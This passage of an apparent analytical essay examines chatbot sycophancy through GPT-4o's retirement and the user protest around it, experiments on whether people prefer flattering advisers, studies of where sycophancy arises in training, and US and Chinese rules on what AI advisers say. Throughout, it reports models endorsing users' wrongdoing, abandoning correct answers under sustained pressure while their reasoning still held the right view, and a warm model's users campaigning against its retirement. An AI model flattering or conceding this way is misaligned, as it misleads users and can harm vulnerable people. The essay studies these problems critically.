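Few of these reasons amount to a request for false agreement. A novelist can miss a familiar writing partner without wanting it to praise bad chapters. But GPT-4o's warmth came with its tendency to agree, so users who asked for the warmth also got the agreement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, an adviser that people grow fond of has defenders that a blunter one lacks, regardless of how good its advice is.

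OpenAI restored GPT-4o with limits. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Customers could therefore use GPT-4o for most purposes but lose it in conversations where false reassurance might do the most harm. Wu found that users also objected to this switching.

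### How the protest influenced later models

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

When OpenAI (2026) later announced GPT-4o's retirement, it wrote that feedback from customers who had wanted the model back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It had worked on their personality, strengthened their support for creative work and given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI made these changes through training, but partly because of how customers had reacted when it first retired GPT-4o.

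It is harder to tell whether the new models also agreed with users more. OpenAI reports safety tests in system cards, and the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes two relevant measures. One covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and the other covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The table shows how often each model followed OpenAI's rules in deliberately difficult conversations.

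| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 88.3% | 94.5% |

The failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% in October to 5.5% in November, but was still far below August's 31.2%. Early results from live users also suggested, with low statistical confidence, that the model was performing worse on this measure. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating.

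These scores are weak evidence about sycophancy, because a model can encourage dependence without endorsing false beliefs or bad business plans, and vice versa. OpenAI did not attribute the decline to its work on personality. The figures are consistent with the protest having made GPT-5.1 somewhat more accommodating than its immediate predecessor, but other changes to the model could have had the same effect.

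### The retirement of February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that it had made the improvements users asked for, that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that those users could number about 100,000.

The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, because OpenAI restored the model in August only for paying customers, who had to pick it over a newer default. If, for example, OpenAI counted all users and one in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. That would still be a small minority, but a company that retires models based on usage also influences that usage by choosing the default model and deciding who has to pay for the alternatives.

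The protest was fiercer this time. PiunikaWeb (2026) described anger at the two weeks' notice and plans to demonstrate at OpenAI's headquarters. In *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Wu used a language model to sort the posts. The categories do not separate a wish for warmth from a wish for agreement.

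OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. The decision was less risky than in August because most customers had already moved to newer models, which offered a "Friendly" style. In November, a member of the company's technical staff had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon.

The retirement was also fairly routine. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, though some customers kept access for a few more days. It retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Compared with these retirements, GPT-4o's removal was less unusual than the six extra months it remained available.

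Lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to be wary of the model, though its retirement notice didn't mention them. Adam Raine, a California teenager, took his own life in April 2025 after talking with ChatGPT about suicide, and his parents sued that August. By November the company faced five wrongful-death suits, and The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) reported that the Raine case would put chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

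Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and the post-mortem describes the April update as a mistake. But the suits could change what OpenAI gains from an agreeable model, because a court can hold the company responsible for what happened after a user read an answer, which a thumbs-up given at the time doesn't record.

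### Whether user pressure favoured agreement

There is a good case that user pressure favoured the agreeable adviser. HH won because people liked it and came back. The August protest reversed GPT-4o's retirement, and the protesters' wishes influenced the next two models. Only a few hundred accounts posted under the protest's hashtag, although many other people complained elsewhere.

The same events also support MacAskill and Davidson's argument that companies have room to choose. OpenAI withdrew HH despite its good test results. It replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, and when it removed GPT-4o again six months later, it did not give in to a larger campaign to keep the model. Not all users pushed for a more agreeable ChatGPT. The April complaints led to a less flattering one, and without them OpenAI might have kept HH for longer.

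The retirement is hard to interpret because a model's traits can carry over to its successors. OpenAI said it could retire GPT-4o partly because it had built what people valued into the newer models. If that was only warmth, OpenAI kept what users liked without what misled them. This should be possible, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and sycophantic agreement can vary separately inside a model. If the newer models also inherited the tendency to agree, much of the problem remained after GPT-4o was retired. Comparable sycophancy scores for GPT-4o and each of its successors would help show which happened.

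### What OpenAI has published since

Platformer reported that OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic when it launched the model. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the company's rules for their behaviour, including rules on honesty, personality and tone. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. These results suggest real improvement, but the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, another OpenAI model graded the responses, and Guo and Wolfe gave no separate figure for sycophancy.

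Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has a sycophancy score. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but not sycophancy. The same is true of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August. The last two cards also report hallucination, one of the problems OpenAI had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch.

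Other developers have published sycophancy scores. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an automated audit in which Anthropic rated its models for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, over roughly 4,000 investigations each. Anthropic's definition combines excessive praise, agreement and apology, so readers can't tell from the average whether a model has stopped endorsing mistakes or has only become less gushing. They can still use it to check whether one release did better than the last on the same test.

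OpenAI has kept part of its promise to take behaviour more seriously. By the release of GPT-5.1, it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch tests. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch over sycophancy, because its system cards describe released models and would not normally mention one that it held back.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the August 2026 models, even though it did worse than the previous default model in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI noted that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during tests with live users. It had given a similar reason for releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March.

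In both cases, as in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead after reassuring results from live users, despite a warning from another test. The live tests of 2026 used a better measure, because they checked for harmful replies instead of counting how many people were pleased. But they may miss rare problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that harmful replies are so uncommon, and its A/B tests so small, that the results have wide margins of error.

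OpenAI has since made some behaviour tests binding. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company introduced alignment tests that can stop even its own staff from using a model. It did so because Astra can act autonomously and can find and exploit unknown security flaws, which are very different dangers from flattering users about their bad ideas.

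## Experiments on whether people choose the flattering model

OpenAI's A/B test could not show how much flattery helped HH win, because HH also differed from the older version in other ways. Two large studies from 2026 instead varied the flattery on purpose to see how people reacted. In one, people preferred the flattering chatbot, but in the other they slightly preferred the less flattering one.

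### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the chart shows each model's difference from the human rate, which was 39% for everyday requests for advice.

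They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

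Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of such endorsement. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Some replies sounded warm and human, and others neutral and machine-like. In the second, 801 people read the neutral replies and were told that either a person or an AI had written them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

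The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after endorsement than after disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
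| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likely to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people presumably had firmer views, but the intention to return was still about 13% higher after flattery. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

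A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that an AI had written the reply didn't protect them from the flattery's effects, although they trusted the reply less. Participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest", as Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts. Someone who wants an impartial adviser may therefore choose a flattering one by mistake.

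The evidence on choice is weaker than the evidence on judgement. Participants said how likely they were to return, but nobody had to pick one adviser over another or come back a week later. Flattery was also compared only with disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval and so did not include a neutral version.

### Advice about economic decisions

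Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied advice on 30 tasks from economic research on choice, including investing money, estimating a tax bill, forecasting earnings and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each of the 1,510 participants completed ten of the tasks. After reading a task, they said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision in one of three randomly assigned conditions: with no chat, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

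The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, first asking them about sycophancy, and 82% predicted that such advice would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

Without a chat, people with opposite leanings ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary.) The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic chatbot hardly changed it. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. On matters of taste, it is less clear whether moving closer together was an improvement, though participants did become more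 confident in their choices.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later conversation. One of these choices took effect for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, so people had some reason to answer honestly. The extra sycophancy lowered usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03 points on five-point scales. It also reduced the share who wanted the chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%, though that difference could plausibly be due to chance. These tiny effects are evidence against a strong demand for more flattery, but they do little to show that people reject it.

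The underlying model mattered more. Participants, who did not know which model they had used, were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. The #Keep4o protesters wanted to keep GPT-4o, but they had often lost a companion or a long-standing working partner, and a three-minute chat about savings is too short to form that kind of tie.

### How both results could be true

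The two studies imply opposite trends in a flattering adviser's market share. Suppose a flattering adviser and a less flattering one start with equal shares, and people's answers translate directly into renewals. If the flattering adviser were renewed 13% more often, as the stated intentions in the personal-conflict study might suggest, its share would grow to 53% after one round and 65% after five. With the figures from the economic tasks, its share would instead fall to 49% after one round and 47% after five. These numbers only illustrate how much the studies disagree, because answers on a rating scale are not renewals.

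The two studies' results differ partly because people were choosing between different chatbots. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed the user with one that disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, mildly supportive chatbot with a more supportive one. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats about real conflicts, the flattering chatbot was about as flattering as commercial models. In Conlon and Schwardmann's economic tasks, the ordinary chatbot was the one typical of the market. In both studies, then, people preferred the chatbot closest to what companies already sell.

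Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, users would be less likely to choose an adviser much blunter than today's models, but no more likely to choose one that flattered more. The market would look stable, but at a level that is already sycophantic. Neither study tested this properly, which would require comparing blunt, ordinary and very flattering versions of one adviser on the same problem.

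The subject matter also differed. A person has little reason to feel hurt when told to put more money in a savings account, but she has to think worse of herself if she hears that she treated her sister badly. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others in how much the chatbot drew people together, but giving part of $3 to a stranger is a mild test of self-image. They accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

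Rajtmajer (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, presented the same conduct and opinions to seven models, either as the user's own or as someone else's. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism when the material was presented as the user's own, most of all when the user seemed lonely or distressed. They often became non-committal instead of agreeing outright.

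Users' tastes seem to differ in a similar way. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found flattery irritating and wanted ChatGPT to get to the point, while people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation. People who post about flattery aren't typical users, so the study shows that both groups exist but not how large they are.

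Another difference is that extra sycophancy made the economic chatbot state fewer facts and give the right answer less often, so people may have disliked it for being less informative. In the personal-conflict experiments with imagined disputes, people preferred the flattering reply even though it contradicted the forum's verdict and was worse advice by that standard. Neither study ran the cleanest test of the claim, which would compare two equally accurate advisers that differ only in how agreeable they are.

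An unfinished experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, may come closer. It separates "numerical" sycophancy, where the AI moves its answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is praise and reassurance. By varying the praise while keeping the answer the same, the researchers could see whether people rely more on advice that only sounds nicer.

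### Allowing for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their main result by suggesting that people expect chatbots to be supportive and discount what they say accordingly. If an adviser calls every plan promising, a sensible listener ignores the word and pays attention when the adviser mentions a problem. The chatbot's objections would then still carry information, and people with opposite leanings would move closer together. Extra sycophancy would do harm only when it exceeded what people expected.

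There is some evidence that people discount an AI's advice when they expect it to be slanted. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned to allow for its slant. In the personal-conflict study, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. The bank's credit committee was also easiest to mislead when it didn't allow for yes-men. But frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, and the discounting explanation is plausible but not well tested.

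Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that flattery helps people accept criticism and found none. Extra supporting arguments did not make a chatbot's objections or facts more effective, and the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattering language did. Cheng and colleagues likewise found a large effect from endorsement but little from a warm tone.

An institution choosing an adviser can rely on discounting only to a point. A reader who knows how often an adviser reassures people can discount its reassuring summary, but she cannot recover a problem that it never mentioned. And if people manage to correct for an adviser's slant, they have less reason to drop that adviser.

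### Whether models have become more sycophantic

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in models' sycophancy since 2024, though one might expect newer models to flatter more if users' choices were steadily rewarding flattery. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the estimated change since 2024 was a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero.

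This flat trend is good evidence that developers have not been making models steadily more supportive on such questions. It is weaker evidence about selection, because each model counts once, however many people use it. If millions of users moved from a blunt model to an agreeable one, users would on average get more agreeable advice, but the trend would stay flat.

Queen and Zou (2026), at Stanford, found a less reassuring trend in how a model's praise follows the user's preference. Models rate an essay more highly when told that the user likes it, for example, and this effect has become stronger. Their paper, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. It counted 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect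 remained. Only three, or 6%, had become stronger, including the one on praise.

Six of the 11 findings that Queen and Zou grouped under sycophancy and deception no longer held for newer models, so their results do not mean that sycophancy as a whole has grown. For example, newer models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when users challenged them. Developers can check a sum or a historical date automatically but have no answer key for the quality of an essay, which may be why this behaviour faded while flattering feedback on essays persisted.

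The two trend studies are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann also rated how flattering each reply was and found no significant trend in the amount of flattery, whereas Queen and Zou measured how much praise depends on what the user wants to hear. A model that told every user that her essay was brilliant would score high on flattery, but its praise would not depend on her preference. Praise that shifts with the user's hopes is more troubling for an institution, because a manager can learn to ignore a compliment that everyone gets.

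Most such tests are shorter than real use. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 rounds. All seven models tested gave way more often as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely linked to giving way. In models whose reasoning Huang could read, the reasoning often still contained the correct position even when the reply conceded the point. So a model that passes a test with one or two challenges may still yield to an executive who keeps arguing.

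Memory can have a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more when they had information about the user. A stored user profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 45%. The comparison of 102 models used only first replies to strangers, so even if those replies have not changed since 2024, people may be getting more agreeable advice as companies add memory to their products.

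### Where the sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it from people's ratings during preference tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. In three tests, they measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often it validated users, accepted their assumptions or avoided direct guidance when giving personal advice. The table gives the sycophancy rates after each stage.

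| Test and model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Drops correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Drops correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Shares user's opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Shares user's opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
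| Shares user's opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Personal advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Personal advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Personal advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five it lowered sycophancy or left it unchanged. Most of the sycophancy, including most of the tendency to validate people, was present before preference tuning. Models that had only been pre-trained dropped correct answers most often, but instruction tuning did not always reduce this. In SmolLM3, an extra stage between pre-training and instruction tuning had cut the rate to 24.5%, and instruction tuning then raised it to 53.4%.

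OLMo 3's rate of siding with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This was the largest late increase, and it had nothing to do with ratings.

Yang and colleagues also looked for an internal pattern of activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly each set of training data triggered it. Instruction-tuning examples triggered it about as strongly as preference-tuning examples, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples. This suggests that the people who assemble the instruction data have at least as much influence over sycophancy as the people who rate answers.

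Ratings may still contribute to sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers triggered the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones did, which fits the earlier finding that raters favour agreement. Much of the instruction data was also written by commercial models that had been through preference tuning themselves, so raters' tastes could have entered indirectly. The three models each have at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

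The usual explanation is therefore only partly right. Ratings can make a model more flattering, and OpenAI believes its thumbs-up signal helped do this to HH. But a developer that stopped using ratings could still produce a sycophantic model, because the examples the model learned from were sycophantic. The starting model also plays an important role in Shapira and colleagues' theory.

Selection for agreeableness could also work through training data. If developers prefer to use popular chatbots to write their training examples, a model that won its users partly by being agreeable could pass that trait on to models that nobody has rated yet. Yang and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

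### From individuals to institutions

In all these experiments, individuals chose for themselves. No managers, officials or purchasers chose an adviser for an organisation, so the experiments did not directly test whether institutions' decisions favour agreeable systems.

Either result could apply when an organisation chooses the model. A purchasing department that never chats with the system isn't flattered by its answers and may care mainly about price and accuracy. If it relies on staff surveys, though, its choice will reflect the staff's preferences. Business advice can also be more personal than the economic tasks. A manager who asks for comments on her own reorganisation plan is more like someone asking whether she wronged her sister than someone estimating a tax bill.

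Organisations can also test advisers in ways that few individuals do. One startup founder in Noshin and colleagues' collection deliberately gave ChatGPT bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. A purchaser could run the same test on every system on its shortlist. But the founder had been relying heavily on ChatGPT for the startup before reporting this, and a company might also run the test only after signing the contract.

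A bank could run the missing experiment on its own branches. It would give some branches an adviser that states its estimates of loan default bluntly, and others an adviser that gives the same estimates in softer wording. The bank would ask each branch after three months whether it wanted to renew its adviser, and ask again once the loans had been repaid or had defaulted.

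## Rules in the United States and China on what AI systems may say

The American and Chinese governments choose AI advisers for other people, and both have rules that base the choice on what a system says. US federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Companies in China must assess any chatbot that could influence public opinion, including checking whether its answers incite people to overthrow the socialist system.

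### The American order and its two principles

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. In it, he argued that ideology built into AI models can make their answers less accurate, and he gave three examples. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures users requested. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate private companies' models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas.

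The order limits agencies to models developed under two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and state uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

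An adviser that followed the first principle would correct an official's mistakes and tell her when the evidence was weak, which is the opposite of what an agreeable adviser does. The second principle is harder to apply. Suppose a housing agency asks a model whether lenders charged Black and white borrowers different interest rates when their credit records were the same, and the data show that they did. Truth-seeking requires the model to report the gap. But the order's description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", so a nervous vendor might prefer a model that reports the gap without discussing discrimination as a possible cause. Morris's foreign policy analyst had the same problem when she recommended a hard line on Cuba to avoid looking soft on communism.

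The vendor would have a good defence if the evidence supported the explanation, because the order puts accuracy first when it explains what is wrong with biased models. As worded, the neutrality principle would also forbid a model that slanted its answers to the right. But conservatives complain about all three of Trump's examples and the only dogma he named, so vendors know which kind of bias the administration is most likely to look for.

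### What vendors must disclose and what a breach costs

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry out the order. Its memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It applies to every large language model an agency buys, except those in national security systems, where the office only encourages agencies to follow it.

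Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

A vendor could supply all four without testing its model for political bias. An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, including the results of bias tests, the system prompt, the content filters and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

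Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to only weak scrutiny. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. According to IAPP's *How the U.S. DOJ has revamped its AI procurement process*, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, criticized the order itself as counter to good purchasing practice and to the administration's own earlier instructions.

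A vendor that breaks the rules can lose the contract. The memo tells agencies to make the relevant terms "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under the order, the vendor first gets a reasonable time to fix it. If the agency then terminates the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of use.

Without that last rule, an agency that would have to spend $400,000 to move its staff and documents to another system would have a reason to keep the one it has. The rule removes that reason when it lets the agency send the bill to the vendor. This makes it easier to get rid of an inaccurate adviser, but also an unwelcome one, if officials can describe its answers as biased.

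Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

### How agencies have applied the rules

By late 2026, agencies had written noticeably different contract terms from the same two principles. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers that shares the memo's title, contains one of the more demanding versions. Its clause defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must test for bias on sets of questions that the government defines or approves, and check every year that the system still complies. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense,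 by adjusting the model if necessary. Otherwise, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, began with tougher language and then softened it. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and put DEI back into the definition of neutrality. It allowed the government to test a system at any time with questions it did not have to disclose. It also barred systems from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The government's dispute with Anthropic over its Claude models also involved limits set by the vendor.

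GSA published a revised draft of its AI clause in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles". The version that took effect on October 19 mostly dropped that term, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. If a contract is terminated for cause, their liability for decommissioning is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. If decommissioning a system from a $1 million order cost $400,000, the vendor would pay at most $250,000 and the agency would have to cover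 the rest.

These changes made vendors' written duty milder by moving GSA's rule towards accuracy and away from any named ideology. But the government kept the right to run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It also gave itself more freedom to stop using a model. The June draft allowed a suspension until the vendor dealt with performance problems, while the October clause allows one at any time.

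John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, followed with a memo on October 20. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory but gave purchasing staff templates to adapt to each purchase's context and risk. Two military offices could therefore ask the same vendor for different evidence.

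### China's political criteria

Chinese regulation focuses on AI services offered to the public rather than on the government's own purchases. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on August 15, 2023, and cover services offered to people in mainland China. They do not cover companies or research institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

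The stated aims of China's generative AI rules are to promote the technology's healthy development, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect people's lawful rights. The government says it gives equal weight to development and security. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the ruling party's official list of national and civic virtues. It prohibits content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and make their content more accurate and reliable. Article 7 calls for training data that are truer, more objective and more diverse.

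Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, turns these general duties into tests. It lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight come under "socialist core values" and closely follow Article 4, though some of these, such as promoting terrorism, would worry almost any government. The other 23 risks include discrimination by sex or age, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy,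 so most of the list has little to do with protecting those in power.

### How the Chinese tests work

The tests use three banks of questions. The first checks whether a model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. The second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should not refuse.

| What the test checks | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
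|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Willingness to answer permitted questions | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under socialist core values and each of the nine kinds of discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other risks. Companies must update all three banks at least once a month. The body of the standard requires the 90% pass rate, while the two refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods for assessors.

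The third question bank keeps developers from avoiding political mistakes by training a chatbot to decline every question about Chinese politics. It must include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". If assessors draw 300 questions from it, the chatbot can refuse no more than 15. The chatbot therefore has to discuss many sensitive subjects, and its answers must not harm the national image.

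A chatbot can meet the pass rates while failing every question on separatism. Suppose a company builds a 2,000-question bank with only the minimum of 50 questions on that topic. A chatbot that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 but acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5%. In a 500-question refusal bank with 20 questions on separatism, it could answer all 20 and still refuse 96% of the questions. Passing would not protect the company from punishment, because the Interim Measures require it to deal with any illegal content it finds. A company that fears the regulator therefore has reason to aim well above 90%, particularly on politics.

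The standard is less strict about accuracy. It tells companies to make answers fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and to reduce errors, but it sets no general pass rate for correct answers. Assessors check only that the company has technical measures for improving accuracy. Factual errors can still count against a chatbot if they are "false and harmful", or if they are gross errors in a service with special safety needs, such as one giving medical information. "Mainstream perception" is also an odd way to judge truth, since an adviser is most useful when the mainstream is wrong.

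### When a deployment rule becomes a training target

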